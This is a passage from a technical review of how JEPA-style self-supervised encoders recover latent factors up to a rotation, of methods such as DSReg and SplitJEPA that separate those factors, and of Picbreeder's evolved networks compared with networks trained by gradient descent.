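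The theorem is compatible with the impossibility results for unlabelled data because it uses pairs of pictures. Nonlinearly mixed factors could produce exactly the same individual pictures, but the pairs would have to follow a different rule.

### When the assumptions fail

Without the requirement that all factors have the same ρ, an encoder can lose one of them. Suppose a lamp's brightness changes slowly, with ρ = 0.99, while a ball's position changes faster, with ρ = 0.9. The square of the brightness then has a correlation of about 0.98, higher than the position's. If an encoder has two outputs and the loss requires only that they be uncorrelated and have equal variance, its best solution is to store the brightness and its square and drop the position. Klindt and colleagues observed this kind of substitution in an experiment. The encoder avoids it only if the fastest factor's ρ is higher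 than the square of the slowest factor's.

Another theorem shows that the factors must be normally distributed if every optimal representation with uncorrelated outputs of equal variance is linear in them. It assumes that the factors are independent, have the same distribution in both views, and change between views by a predictable amount plus independent noise. For other distributions, the most slowly changing function of a factor always rises or always falls as the factor increases, but along a curve.

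The distortion can be small. For example, if a factor z wanders at random between walls at 0 and 1 and spends equal time everywhere, its slowest function is half a cosine wave, cos(πz), which is steepest in the middle and flattens near the walls. A straight line fitted to this curve accounts for 98.6% of its variance. So the theorem rules out exact linear recovery for non-normal factors, but a linear probe may still work well.

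Normal factors are not enough either, because the rule connecting the two views also matters. For example, if one view flipped the sign of every value between −1 and 1, the factor would still be normal, but the Hermite argument would no longer apply. Klindt and colleagues defend their rule by noting that it is the only one possible if a normal factor changes continuously with constant random noise.

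### Imperfect training and planning

Training never reaches the exact minimum, so Klindt and colleagues also bound the error of an imperfect representation. Let δ be the excess alignment loss over the best a linear representation could achieve, and let ε measure how far the outputs are from being uncorrelated with variance 1. With D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)), the mean squared distance between the representation and some rotation of the true factors is at most

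D + (ε + D)²

In the example where the quadratic part accounts for one fifth of the variance, δ is 0.036 and ε is 0. With ρ = 0.9, D is 0.036/0.18 = 0.2, which equals the quadratic part's share of the variance. The bound is 0.24, and the actual error is 0.21. If ρ were 0.99, the same excess loss would give D = 1.8, and the bound would be too large to be useful. This is because a factor and a distorted version of it give almost the same loss when the two views are nearly identical. Nobody knows ρ for natural images, so the bound can't be calculated for them.

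A final theorem shows that a planner does not need axis-aligned factors if rotation leaves its cost unchanged. For example, rotations preserve distances, so a planner that minimises the distance to a goal picks the same actions whether it works with the true factors or a rotated copy of them. However, the planner also needs a model of how each action changes the representation, and the theorem does not guarantee that a network can learn one.

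### Tests with known factors

LeJEPA recovered the factors almost perfectly in experiments that satisfied the assumptions. Klindt and colleagues scrambled between 2 and 4,096 normally distributed factors with a nonlinear function and trained encoders on pairs with ρ = 0.95. With up to 2,048 factors, linear probes on the representation had an R² above 0.999. Probes on the scrambled data had an R² of about 0.72 to 0.78.

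At 4,096 factors, R² fell to 0.66 with the usual batches of 256 examples, but batches of 1,024 raised it to 0.9994. A batch with fewer examples than dimensions contains too little information about the correlations between outputs. VICReg did as well as SIGReg up to 2,048 factors. The theory predicts this because, when the factors are normally distributed, the proof of linear recovery requires only that the outputs be uncorrelated and have equal variance.

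The encoders in this experiment had an architecture designed to invert the scrambling function, so the experiment mainly tested the loss. An ordinary four-layer network also reached an R² of 0.987 with eight factors. A separate test with two factors showed that the balance between the loss terms mattered. When SIGReg had half the weight, the encoder produced a Gaussian representation that contained almost no information about the factors.

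The researchers then varied the distribution of the factors, from one with many extreme values to one that was nearly uniform. Linear recovery was best for normally distributed factors, whether the training used SIGReg, VICReg or a contrastive loss. SIGReg performed better than VICReg when the factors had many extreme values.

They also varied the number of outputs, because nobody knows how many factors a natural scene has. With eight factors and only four outputs, the encoder kept about half the information (R² = 0.49). With more outputs than factors, R² stayed above 0.92, but in one setting the encoder filled the spare outputs with nonlinear functions of the factors. A probe could still find the factors in that setting, but the full representation was no longer a rotated copy of them.

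Adding a flexible nonlinear predictor barely changed R², from 0.989 to 0.988. This is encouraging because such a predictor could in principle have hidden a distortion of the representation, but no theorem guarantees this result.

### The same robot arm, with different data

The most informative experiment used images of Reacher, a simulated robot arm whose shoulder and wrist angles were the two latent factors. When Klindt and colleagues drew the angles from a normal distribution and generated pairs using the assumed rule, R² was 0.67 with ρ = 0.3 and 0.95 with ρ = 0.9 or higher.

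They then took joint angles from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy moved the arm towards targets. The results were much worse, even with the same camera, encoder architecture and loss. The table shows the results for pairs of frames separated by different intervals, with the correlation between each joint's angles in the two frames.

| Frames apart | Shoulder correlation | Wrist correlation | R², shoulder from representation | R², wrist from representation | R², representation from angles |
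|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.73 | 0.01 | −0.47 |
| 8 | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.959 | 0.928 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.45 |

The highest score in the last column, across all seven intervals tested, is 0.50. This score measures how well a linear function of the angles predicts the representation, so it is also lower when an encoder stores nonlinear functions of the angles. An ordinary probe, which predicts the angles from the representation, scored about 0.8 for both joints at eight frames.

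The joints' different speeds may explain why the encoder missed the wrist at short intervals. At two frames, the square of the shoulder's correlation is 0.998 and the wrist's correlation is 0.996, so storing another function of the shoulder angle could lower the loss more than storing the wrist angle. At 32 frames, the wrist's correlation is the higher of the two, at 0.928 against 0.920. This comparison is only approximate, because the angles were not normally distributed.

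Several other assumptions failed. The wrist spent much of its time near two preferred positions, and the shoulder sometimes turned so far that different recorded angles looked the same in the images. The researchers tested every encoder on normally distributed angles, so for the encoders trained on episodes, the test data had a different mix of arm positions from the training data. This may have lowered their scores further.

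The experiment shows that identifiability depends on how the data are collected, as well as on the loss and the physical system. A competent policy may visit only a narrow part of the state space. Klindt and colleagues suggest collecting data with exploration that resembles a random walk.

The difference also affected planning. Each plan was a straight line between two states in a representation, with each point on the line matched to the nearest recorded image. With the encoder trained on normal samples, the arm movements were about as direct as straight lines between the true joint angles. With encoders trained on the policy's episodes, the movements were longer and more curved.

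### Natural images and video

Researchers cannot test the theorem directly on ordinary photographs because the true factors are unknown. Klindt and colleagues instead used ImageNet-X, which has yes-or-no labels from human annotators for 17 factors such as pose, background and colour. They fitted linear probes to frozen encoders and averaged the probes' accuracy over the nine factors with enough examples, where guessing would give 50%.

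| Encoder | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| LeJEPA | 67.7% |
| iBOT | 62.8% |
| DINO | 58.9% |
| Same architecture, untrained | 54.5% |
| Random linear map of the pixels | 53.3% |

LeJEPA, iBOT and DINO had the same architecture and training images. LeJEPA also did better than the newer DINOv2 and DINOv3, which scored 65.6% and 64.5% despite training on far more images. But LeJEPA's accuracy was only 62% for colour, 61% for pose and 59% for background. Replacing the linear probes with nonlinear ones raised accuracy by at most three percentage points. Accuracy may be low partly because the labels are noisy human judgements rather than measurements of the underlying quantities.

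The comparison may also favour LeJEPA because the researchers limited every probe to 64 dimensions. For LeJEPA, these were the outputs that its loss had trained, while for the other encoders they were compressed from a larger representation, and the compression may have lost useful information. The tests used a random split of the images, so they did not measure performance on unseen combinations of factors.

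*V-JEPA-LM* (2026) uses linear probes to test what V-JEPA and three other frozen encoders represent about motion in video. V-JEPA scored 80.8 on whether a clip was playing forwards or backwards, compared with 65.1 for VideoMAE, which learns by reconstructing missing pixels. On speed, V-JEPA scored 81.2 and VideoMAE 76.8. All four encoders scored above 95 on the direction of motion, but a probe could solve that task from an object's position at the start of the clip. Some information about change over time is therefore easier to read from V-JEPA than from VideoMAE, but these tests do not establish whether V-JEPA represents speed and direction of motion along orthogonal directions.

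A JEPA can also miss motion entirely. LeWorldModel extends LeJEPA's approach to agents that choose actions. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) tested LeWorldModel's released networks on four benchmarks and found that linear probes recovered position with an R² of about 0.94 to 0.98. Even with two or three consecutive frames, probes for velocity did no better than probes trained on shuffled labels.

The likely reason is that LeWorldModel's target is the representation of a single frame, and a single frame of a moving ball does not show how fast it is moving. This violates a basic condition of the theorem, that every factor can be determined from the encoder's input. V-JEPA does not have this limitation because its encoder receives patches that extend over time, as *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) describes for V-JEPA 2.

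### Does predicting physics produce the physical variables?

*Readable Is Not Steerable* (Modgil, 2026) tested whether a JEPA's representation contains physical quantities because the network learned to predict how the world changes. The test used simulated two-dimensional fluid flow, with criteria fixed in advance. The JEPA predicted the representation of a later frame and used VICReg's penalties on variance and correlation.

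Modgil compared it with an untrained network and two trained controls. One was a JEPA trained on artificial motion that did not follow the laws of fluid dynamics. The other was trained without motion, only to give similar representations to shifted, rotated or reflected copies of the same frame. The table gives the R² of linear probes on simulated fluid flow, with the first three quantities on logarithmic scales.

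| Quantity | Untrained | JEPA, fluid motion | JEPA, artificial motion | Single frames only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total strength of rotation | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Fine-scale variation in rotation | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Number of vortices | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Area dominated by rotation | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The JEPA made most of these quantities easier to read than the untrained network did, but the controls did about as well or better without learning any fluid dynamics. The JEPA also made the fluid's viscosity, which affects how the flow changes over time, no easier to read than the untrained network did. The comparison is imperfect because the artificial motion was slower, and so easier to predict, and because the single-frame network saw transformed images that the JEPA did not. The study used one small architecture, and its JEPA was still improving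 slowly when training ended. Even so, the study is good evidence that a high probe score does not show that predicting physics produced the representation.

Further experiments added VICReg's penalties to autoencoders. In one type of autoencoder, this raised the R² for the strength of rotation from 0.86 to 0.93. But it lowered the correlation between rotation strength and whichever of the three slowest-changing directions in the representation matched it best, from 0.86 to 0.52. This is consistent with the theory, in which equalising the variance helps linear probes but does not give each factor a distinctive axis. However, the penalties also made the autoencoders much worse at reconstructing the flow, which may have contributed to the drop in correlation.

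Reading a quantity from a representation is also easier than controlling it. In autoencoders and networks that predict pixels, Modgil found a direction in the representation that had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the balance between large and small swirls. Moving the representation along that direction barely changed the network's output picture. JEPAs do not produce pictures, so this experiment does not test them directly, but the same problem could arise when a planner or another network uses a JEPA's representation.

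## What makes a predictive architecture separate the individual variables?

Even when its assumptions hold and training succeeds, LeJEPA recovers the latent factors only up to a rotation. This matters only for uses of the representation that need each factor to have its own unit.

### What a rotated code can do

The rotated code from the first section stores (size − colour)/√2 and (size + colour)/√2. A linear probe can still read size exactly, since the two units add to √2 × size. Klindt and colleagues proved that planning by distance works too. For example, the small red and large red objects are 2 apart in both the direct and rotated codes.

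In the rotated code, changing only an object's size requires changing both units. Turning the small red object into the large red one takes the code from (0, 1.41) to (1.41, 2.83), so both units have to rise by 1.41. Raising only the first gives (1.41, 1.41), which decodes to a size of 2 and a colour of 0, so the object grows half as much as intended and its colour falls outside the scene's range. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup without moving a nearby knife. If one unit mixes the two positions, a correction meant for the cup also shifts the knife.

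Someone with enough labelled examples can avoid this problem by fitting a probe and editing along its direction. The rotation matters more when labels are scarce or when a module uses only a few units. If an object's size halves at every step and its colour stays the same, each unit's next value in the direct code depends only on that unit's current value. In the rotated code, each unit's next value depends on both units. For example, the first unit's next value is 0.75 × first unit − 0.25 × second unit. A predictive model that allows only one input per output would therefore be exact for the direct code but wrong for the rotated one.

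Zheng and colleagues took encoders trained on images with eight factors and compared each representation before and after a rotation that aligned its units with the factors. On one set of images, probes that used all the units had an R² of 0.92 both before and after the rotation. Probes that used one unit and a handful of labels had an R² of −0.08 before the rotation, which is worse than always guessing the average, and 0.88 after it.

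Arbitrary coordinates also make modules harder to reuse. Zhang and colleagues point out that separately trained JEPAs can differ by a linear map, so a module built for one network's units may need such a map to work with another's.

### DSReg: which pixels does each factor affect?

DSReg (dependency-sparsity regularization) starts from a representation that is already correct up to a rotation, such as LeJEPA's. Since rotating normally distributed factors leaves their distribution unchanged, DSReg uses the way the observations depend on the representation to look for the right rotation.

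A factor's footprint is the set of observed variables, such as pixels, that it affects in at least some states of the world. DSReg's main condition, Structural Diversity, is that no two factors have the same footprint. Footprints may overlap, and one may lie entirely inside another. For example, a lamp can affect every pixel while a ball's colour affects only a few. Earlier conditions of this kind excluded this case.

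Suppose one pixel depends only on size and another only on colour, each with a slope of 1. Each unit in the direct code affects one pixel, giving two effects, whereas each unit in the rotated code affects both pixels, giving four effects of strength 0.71 each. DSReg searches for the rotation with the fewest effects.

This count can fail if effects cancel. Suppose pixel A equals the ball's brightness plus the lamp's, and pixel B equals the lamp's brightness alone. The true factors have three effects. If two units instead store the sum and the difference of the brightnesses, pixel A depends only on the sum and pixel B depends on both units, so the count is also three. DSReg therefore also requires that no fixed mixture of the factors can cancel a pixel's dependence on them in every state. If the lamp's effect on pixel A changed with its brightness, the cancellation would not hold in every state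 and the two counts would differ.

Under these conditions, Zheng and colleagues prove that the code with the fewest effects has one factor per unit. If nothing cancels, a unit that mixes several factors affects every pixel that any of them affects. For any rotation, we can also assign each unit a different factor from its own mixture. Replacing each mixture with its assigned factor cannot increase the number of effects. The number could stay the same only if each assigned factor's footprint contained the footprints of all the other factors in its unit's mixture. For the unit whose assigned factor has the smallest footprint of all the mixed factors, this would require the other factors to have the same footprint, which Structural Diversity rules out. The replacement must therefore reduce the count, so a mixed code never has the fewest effects. Only the order and signs of the factors remain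 unknown.

In practice, DSReg freezes the trained encoder and picks a number of representations as anchor points. Around each anchor, a regression estimates a matrix Bₐ, which describes how the observations change with the representation. The method then searches for the rotation R that minimises

L(R) = (1/m) Σₐ ‖BₐRᵀ‖₁

where m is the number of anchors and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a matrix's entries. In the two-pixel example, this sum is 2 for the direct code and 2.83 for the rotated one. DSReg needs no labels and trains no decoder to reconstruct the observations. However, the sum depends on the strength of the effects as well as their number, so its minimum is sometimes a slightly mixed code even when the exact count would give the right answer.

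Zheng and colleagues tested DSReg on 3DShapes, a set of rendered scenes that vary in six factors. Their main score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs each unit with a different factor and averages the absolute correlations. The MCC is 1 for the direct code and 0.71 for the 45-degree code if the factors are independent and equally variable. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

| Method | MCC | D | R² of linear probes |
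|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| LeJEPA | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| LeJEPA with DSReg | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The comparison with β-VAE is weak because β was not tuned and β-VAE was trained on single images instead of pairs. The comparison with LeJEPA is much stronger because DSReg rotates the same frozen representation. In a separate test on artificial data, methods that chose a rotation from the representation alone reached an MCC of at most 0.64, compared with 0.90 for DSReg.

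Other experiments support the theory's conditions. When two factors had identical footprints, DSReg separated them from the other factors but not from each other. When the observations were linear functions of overlapping factors, DSReg returned a mixed code, but making about a tenth of each function nonlinear raised the MCC to 0.9.

Zheng and colleagues call Structural Diversity a mild requirement and suggest that the real world may not produce identical footprints. A ball that can move anywhere in a picture seems to be a counterexample. Across all the ball's positions, its horizontal and vertical coordinates each affect every pixel, so the theorem does not guarantee that they can be separated. The practical version might still favor one rotation because it takes the strength of the effects into account. On dSprites, a set of images in which both coordinates of a shape's position vary, DSReg's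 MCC was only about 0.60. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the encoder, whose linear probes had an R² of just 0.53, but the similar footprints may have contributed.

The number of factors is also uncertain. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) points out that LeJEPA's recovery theorem covers only encoders with as many outputs as factors, and that with more outputs it is unclear which directions contain the factors. Zheng and colleagues trained encoders with up to 32 outputs on worlds with eight factors and kept the eight directions on which the observations depended most. DSReg then came within 0.001 of the best rotation found with labels, but the test still used the true number of factors.

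### Angles need a different target

LeJEPA's Gaussian target does not suit every kind of factor. The possible positions of a joint that turns freely form a circle, because 359° is almost the same direction as 1°. The positions of two such joints together form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and viewing directions form a sphere. A Gaussian distribution covers a flat space that never wraps around, so an encoder forced to match it may have to cut, fold or flatten these shapes.

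Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to such factors in *Beyond Gaussian Worlds*. They assume that the second view comes from a random walk along the surface and require the representation to have the same distribution as the factors, such as a uniform distribution over a sphere. Linear recovery then works if the surface's coordinates change more slowly between views than any nonlinear function of them.

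A point at angle θ on a circle has coordinates cos θ and sin θ. If cos θ has a correlation of 0.9 between views, cos 2θ has a correlation of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. In the Gaussian world, the square of a factor with the same correlation of 0.9 would have a correlation of 0.81. A distorted representation is therefore easier to rule out on the circle. Spheres also have this advantage, but it shrinks as their dimension grows.

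The representation can still differ by any rotation or reflection that maps the surface onto itself. For a sphere, this includes every rotation, so the axes are still arbitrary. For the torus of a two-jointed arm, these transformations can only turn or flip each circle or swap the two circles, so each joint gets its own pair of units. This separation follows from the choice of target, because specifying a torus already specifies two circular factors.

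Nicollier and colleagues tested three worlds: a robot that moves in a plane, an object seen from different directions, and the two-jointed Reacher arm. They trained encoders for each world with all three targets and measured how well linear probes recovered the true state:

| World | Gaussian target | Sphere target | Torus target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in a plane (Gaussian) | 0.995 | 0.909 | 0.606 |
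| Viewing direction (sphere) | 0.669 | 0.998 | 0.921 |
| Two joint angles (torus) | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.996 |

The matching target was best in every world, but the 0.996 for the torus averages only the five successful runs out of ten. The other five averaged 0.597, perhaps because they had learned only one of the two angles. Their alignment loss was higher, so a researcher could have identified the failed runs without labels.

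The Gaussian target scored low partly because of its shape and partly because it had only two units, while a point on the sphere has three coordinates and a point on the torus, in this form, has four. Two units can hold at most two thirds of the variance of three equally variable, uncorrelated coordinates, and half the variance of four. The probes recovered almost exactly these fractions. In the torus world, the representation was itself nearly a linear function of the true state (R² = 0.986), so the encoder had kept two undistorted directions and lost the rest.

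Another experiment by Nicollier and colleagues addressed this problem by giving a Gaussian target as many units as the state had coordinates. The state was a point on a 128-dimensional product of two spheres. Linear probes had an R² of 0.97 with the matching target, 0.79 with the larger Gaussian target and 0.75 with a Gaussian target that had two fewer units. The shape of the target therefore matters even when it has enough units.

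### SplitJEPA: using what stays the same

*SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the representation into one block for factors that stay the same between related views and another for factors that change. For example, the camera may move or the lights may dim while the task and the objects stay the same.

SplitJEPA uses two kinds of pairs. Training on ordinary predictive pairs recovers all the factors up to a rotation, as in LeJEPA. The two views in a matched pair share the exact values of the constant factors but differ in the others, and an extra loss term penalises any difference between them in the first block of the representation.

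In the two-factor example, a matched pair might show a small red object and a small blue one. The first unit of the rotated code would change from 0 to −1.41, which the extra term penalises. The penalty disappears only if the first unit does not depend on colour. Because the code is a rotation or reflection of the factors, the first unit must then be size or its negative, and the second colour or its negative.

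With more factors, the differences between matched pairs must together cover every direction in which the changing factors can vary, though no single pair has to change all of them. If the lighting always dims by the same amount as the camera moves, some combination of the two never changes, and the loss cannot distinguish it from a constant factor. The theorem also assumes LeJEPA's Gaussian world and known block sizes. It guarantees that the blocks are separated, but factors within a block can remain mixed.

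In a test on artificial data, linear probes on the whole representation had an R² of 0.998. When probes for the constant factors used only the first block, their R² was 0.961 with LeJEPA and 0.998 with SplitJEPA. LeJEPA left little mixing to remove, so a control with shuffled pairs is more informative. SplitJEPA scored 0.713 in that control, which shows that it needs pairs that really share the constant factors.

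Hua and colleagues also trained simulated robots to imitate successful demonstrations. The matched pairs included different attempts at the same task, which satisfy the theorem's assumptions only approximately. The table shows how often the robot got a cube to within 10 cm of its goal.

| Representation | Pushing, usual camera | Pushing, new camera | Picking up, usual camera | Picking up, new camera |
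|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | 67% | 25% | 16% | 10% |
| SplitJEPA, constant block only | 99% | 72% | 45% | 30% |
| SplitJEPA, both blocks | 99% | 75% | 46% | 28% |

Using both blocks worked about as well as using only the constant one, so the robot did not have to ignore the changing factors to cope with a new camera. Training on matched pairs clearly helped, since removing the extra loss term greatly reduced success at pushing from a new camera. But the experiment does not show that keeping the blocks separate made the robot more robust.

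### Dividing the representation by design

Designers can also divide a representation according to what the agent controls or what affects its reward. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) started from a video model that is not a JEPA, because its encoder had learned by reconstructing frames. The paper froze the encoder and trained new networks to convert the encoder's output into four groups of units, one for each combination of controllable or not and relevant to reward or not. Only the controllable groups receive the agent's action as an input, and a reward predictor uses only the two reward-relevant groups.

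To test the division, the researchers changed only the background in two tasks. In the divided representation, 79% of the resulting change in one task and 74% in the other fell in the reward-irrelevant groups, compared with 44% and 46% in the corresponding half of the original representation.

CausalDreamer planned better than the original model on some tasks. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1, it averaged 0.199 on ten familiar tasks, compared with 0.175 for the original, and 0.307 on six altered tasks, compared with 0.246. The gains on the altered tasks came from changed backgrounds and objects, while CausalDreamer did worse on all three changed mazes. Neither model did meaningfully better than random actions in four new environments. Jha and colleagues did not test whether these differences were statistically significant.

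The training also does not ensure that the groups match their names. Every group is computed from the whole frame, so an "uncontrollable" group can still contain the position of the agent's own arm. No loss term removes such information, and none removes reward information from the reward-irrelevant groups. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the controllable groups capture the effects of actions.

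*CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) adds losses of this kind to LeWorldModel, the version of LeJEPA for agents. The losses train the encoder so that a small network can work out the agent's action from two successive states of the controllable group, but not from the uncontrollable group. The planner uses only the controllable group.

The models were trained and tested on scenes with two coloured rectangles that moved along the edge of the image and never hid the task. In the Reacher task, LeWorldModel succeeded in 7% of trials and CF-JEPA in 48%. Without the rectangles, LeWorldModel did better than CF-JEPA, succeeding in 86% of trials compared with 61%. The effective dimension of LeWorldModel's representation collapsed from 48 without the rectangles to about 2 with them, even though its loss includes SIGReg.

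Results on PushT, a task in which the agent pushes a block, suggest one drawback of fixing the groups in advance. CF-JEPA succeeded in 78% of trials after training without rectangles, but a version trained with them succeeded in 87%, even when tested without them. Byrd and colleagues suggest that SIGReg forces the encoder to fill all 64 uncontrollable units. Without rectangles, PushT contains nothing uncontrollable, so the encoder may fill those units with useful information that the planner then cannot use. Linear probes support this explanation, since they recovered the block's position and angle from the controllable group better in the version trained with rectangles.

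### Which of these pressures are explicit?

The methods differ in what their designers must know in advance and in how finely they separate the factors:

| Method | Added ingredient | Pressure | What designers must know or assume | Mixing that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSReg | Penalty on the units' effects on observations | Explicit | Gaussian factors with different footprints | None, if the conditions hold |
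| Matched target | Distribution shaped like the factors | Incidental | Shape of the factor space | Symmetries of that shape |
| SplitJEPA | Agreement between matched views | Explicit | Gaussian factors, valid pairs and block sizes | Within each block |
| CausalDreamer | Separate paths for actions and rewards | Explicit | Actions and rewards | Within and between groups |
| CF-JEPA | Losses for predicting actions | Explicit | Actions, and that uncontrollable things never affect controllable ones | Within groups, and between them if training is imperfect |

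The matched target counts as incidental because it is meant to prevent collapse and make the whole state linearly readable. With a torus, it also separates the joints, but only because the designer knew the shape. The other four methods separate factors or groups of factors because their designers added something to do so, so they are not evidence that prediction alone separates them.

The evidence for each method comes from the team that proposed it and is limited to simulated or rendered worlds. Some of the teams overlap. Klindt and Balestriero, who helped develop the LeJEPA theory, co-wrote DSReg, and Zheng also co-wrote SplitJEPA. There is more independent evidence about the earlier methods these build on. Nicollier and colleagues used a different loss to enforce a Gaussian target and confirmed that the target recovers Gaussian factors almost perfectly. Byrd and colleagues found that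 two moving rectangles were enough to make LeWorldModel fail.

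## Did open-ended search give Picbreeder's networks their organised representations?

Nobody designed Picbreeder to separate latent factors or functions. Kenneth Stanley, one of its creators, recalls in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 316* that the team wanted to study open-ended search by letting people steer it on a computer, which would record every step. The organised networks came as a surprise, and the concepts of UFR and FER came later, in an attempt to explain them. If the search did produce this organisation, it did so as a side effect. But the lack of a fixed objective is only one of at least five differences between Picbreeder and ordinary training.

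### Breeding pictures

A visitor to Picbreeder saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents. The site then made 15 new pictures by randomly altering and combining the parents, and the visitor picked again. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue breeding, so many people often contributed to a long lineage. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (Huizinga, Stanley and Clune, 2017) reports that visitors published more than 10,000 pictures. Some visitors had a goal in mind, but the site as a whole had no target.

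Each picture is the output of a small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), which runs once for every pixel. The network receives the pixel's horizontal coordinate x, its vertical coordinate y and its distance from the centre, along with a constant. It returns that pixel's hue, saturation and brightness.

Different units in a CPPN can apply different functions. A sine function repeats, which helps with stripes. Picbreeder's Gaussian function, 2 exp(−u²) − 1, has the same value for u and −u, which helps with symmetry. If a unit applies it to 2x, where x runs from −1 at the left edge of the picture to 1 at the right, the unit's value is 1 down the middle and −0.96 at both edges. A later unit that receives only this value and y will draw the same thing on both sides, mirrored. This network is unified, in that one weight controls the width of both halves. A fractured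 network could produce the same picture with separate units for each half, and changing a weight in one of those units would alter only one side.

CPPNs are unusually easy to inspect because the pixel's position is the only input that varies. An experimenter can calculate a hidden unit's value at each of the 65,536 positions in a 256 × 256 picture and colour the pixels accordingly, which shows everything the unit does.

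Picbreeder breeds its networks with an algorithm called NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), starting from networks with one hidden unit and five connections. Mutations shift the weights at random and occasionally add a connection or insert a new unit into an existing connection, but never delete anything. NEAT also gives each new unit and connection a permanent number, so it can line up matching parts when it combines two parents. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, trace a picture of a skull through 74 generations of this process. Its ancestors look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

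### Two networks, one skull

Kumar and colleagues used this skull to compare the evolved network with one trained by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights to reduce error. They first tried gradient descent on the evolved network's wiring, starting from new random weights. NEAT's wiring is sparse and irregular, with connections that skip several stages of the calculation, and all three attempts stopped improving while their pictures were still poor.

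They therefore converted the evolved network into one with regular layers, in which each unit can connect to every unit in the next layer. They sorted the units by the order in which the network computes them. Where a connection skipped layers, they added units that copy its value forward. The converted network performs exactly the same calculation as the original.

Then they replaced all of its weights with random ones and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the colour of every pixel in the evolved skull. The resulting image looks identical to the original. The two networks have the same layers and activation functions, and they give practically the same output for every possible input.

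The evolved and trained networks' hidden units look very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the later layers. Some units show the overall shape of the skull, and others show the eyes, nose or mouth. All but 24 of the patterns already appear in an earlier layer. In the trained network, the two sides do not seem to match until the output layer, after 12 layers of processing. Many of its units contain fine, irregular patterns that look little like a skull.

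Weight sweeps showed a similar contrast. One weight in the evolved network controls how far the mouth opens, and another makes an eye wink. Most sweeps of this network keep the skull symmetric, and even the wink leaves the rest of the face intact. Sweeps of the trained network nearly always break the symmetry and distort the skull in ways with no obvious meaning.

This test favours the evolved network in one respect. NEAT makes offspring partly by changing weights at random, so Picbreeder's visitors saw the effects of changed weights in every generation. If those changes usually ruined a picture, visitors would have found few of its offspring worth keeping. Gradient descent evaluates only the current picture, so it puts much less pressure on a network to work with altered weights. The evolved skull's orderly response may therefore partly reflect what visitors selected for, rather than an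 advantage that would appear in every kind of test. The pictures of hidden units avoid this problem, although the researchers judged those by eye too.

### Was the order hidden?

The trained network might contain the same orderly parts in a rotated form, spread across many units. Kumar and colleagues checked for this in two ways, first using principal component analysis, which re-expresses a layer's activity along the directions in which it varies most. The resulting pictures were slightly more organised than those of the single units, but far less organised than the evolved network's.

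The other check was the random-direction sweep described earlier. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways and stayed symmetrical, while the trained skull still became distorted. This is good evidence that the trained network lacks a full set of directions that each preserve symmetry. For small changes, a mixture of directions has roughly the sum of their separate effects, so mixtures of such directions would preserve symmetry too. The check is weaker evidence about separate control of the eyes and mouth, because a direction that moved only the mouth could exist and a random direction would almost certainly miss it.

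CPPNs also use an unusual mixture of functions, so the researchers trained networks that used only ReLU, a common function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Many of the hidden units now showed skull shapes, but with erratic fine detail on top that cancelled out by the final output. ReLU networks trained on the study's other two pictures, a butterfly and an apple, were disorganised too.

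The evolved networks for those pictures resemble the evolved skull network. The butterfly's network establishes symmetry early and specifies each part of the pattern once, while the trained version encodes the left and right wings separately. The apple's network draws the stem and the body separately and combines them later, and one of its weights swings the stem around the top of the apple without changing anything else. In the trained version, one weight changes both the apple's size and the stem, and another recolours both the stem and the background.

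### Are the three pictures typical?

Three pictures chosen by the researchers are weak evidence about a site with thousands of pictures. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier study by Huizinga and colleagues, which examined more of the site's pictures and found that organised representations were common.

That study was about canalization, the biological term for how a genome makes some kinds of change likely and others unlikely. For example, leg length varies widely between people, but a person's two legs nearly always match. Huizinga and colleagues looked for something similar in 13 Picbreeder networks by sweeping each connection's weight from −3 to 3 and labelling the effect by eye. They chose one picture, "Spotlight Casting Shadow", because it seemed to contain distinct objects. The other 12 were the pictures visitors had most often chosen to breed further.

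In all 13 networks, some individual connections had a recognisable effect. In the spotlight picture, different connections change the size of the object, the size of its shadow, and the size or position of the spotlight. Others resize the object and the shadow together, as if the object cast the shadow. To check their own labels for bias, the researchers paid online workers who did not know the hypothesis to label the same connections, and the workers gave similar labels. The researchers could afford this check for only one network.

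A picture called "Dolphin" is a counterexample, because most connections in its network change the eye, snout, head and water all at once. It came from the same site, algorithm and kind of network as the well-organised pictures, so these three together do not guarantee good organisation. Its descendants were generally poor, and visitors seldom bred from it. That fits the researchers' view that well-organised networks leave more descendants, but it also suggests that the networks behind the 12 most popular pictures are better organised than average.

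The evidence from the whole collection is weaker. Huizinga and colleagues measured the modularity of 9,585 networks, which is high when units form groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. They compared each network with ten others of the same size, made by randomly adding units and connections to that network's parent. The median difference in modularity was 0.004, on a scale with a maximum of 1. For hierarchy, meaning that a few units influence many others, the median difference was 0.0002. Both differences were statistically significant. Networks with higher scores also had slightly more descendants, but the correlations were 0.026 for modularity and 0.037 for hierarchy, so each score accounts for less than 0.2% of the variance in the number of descendants.

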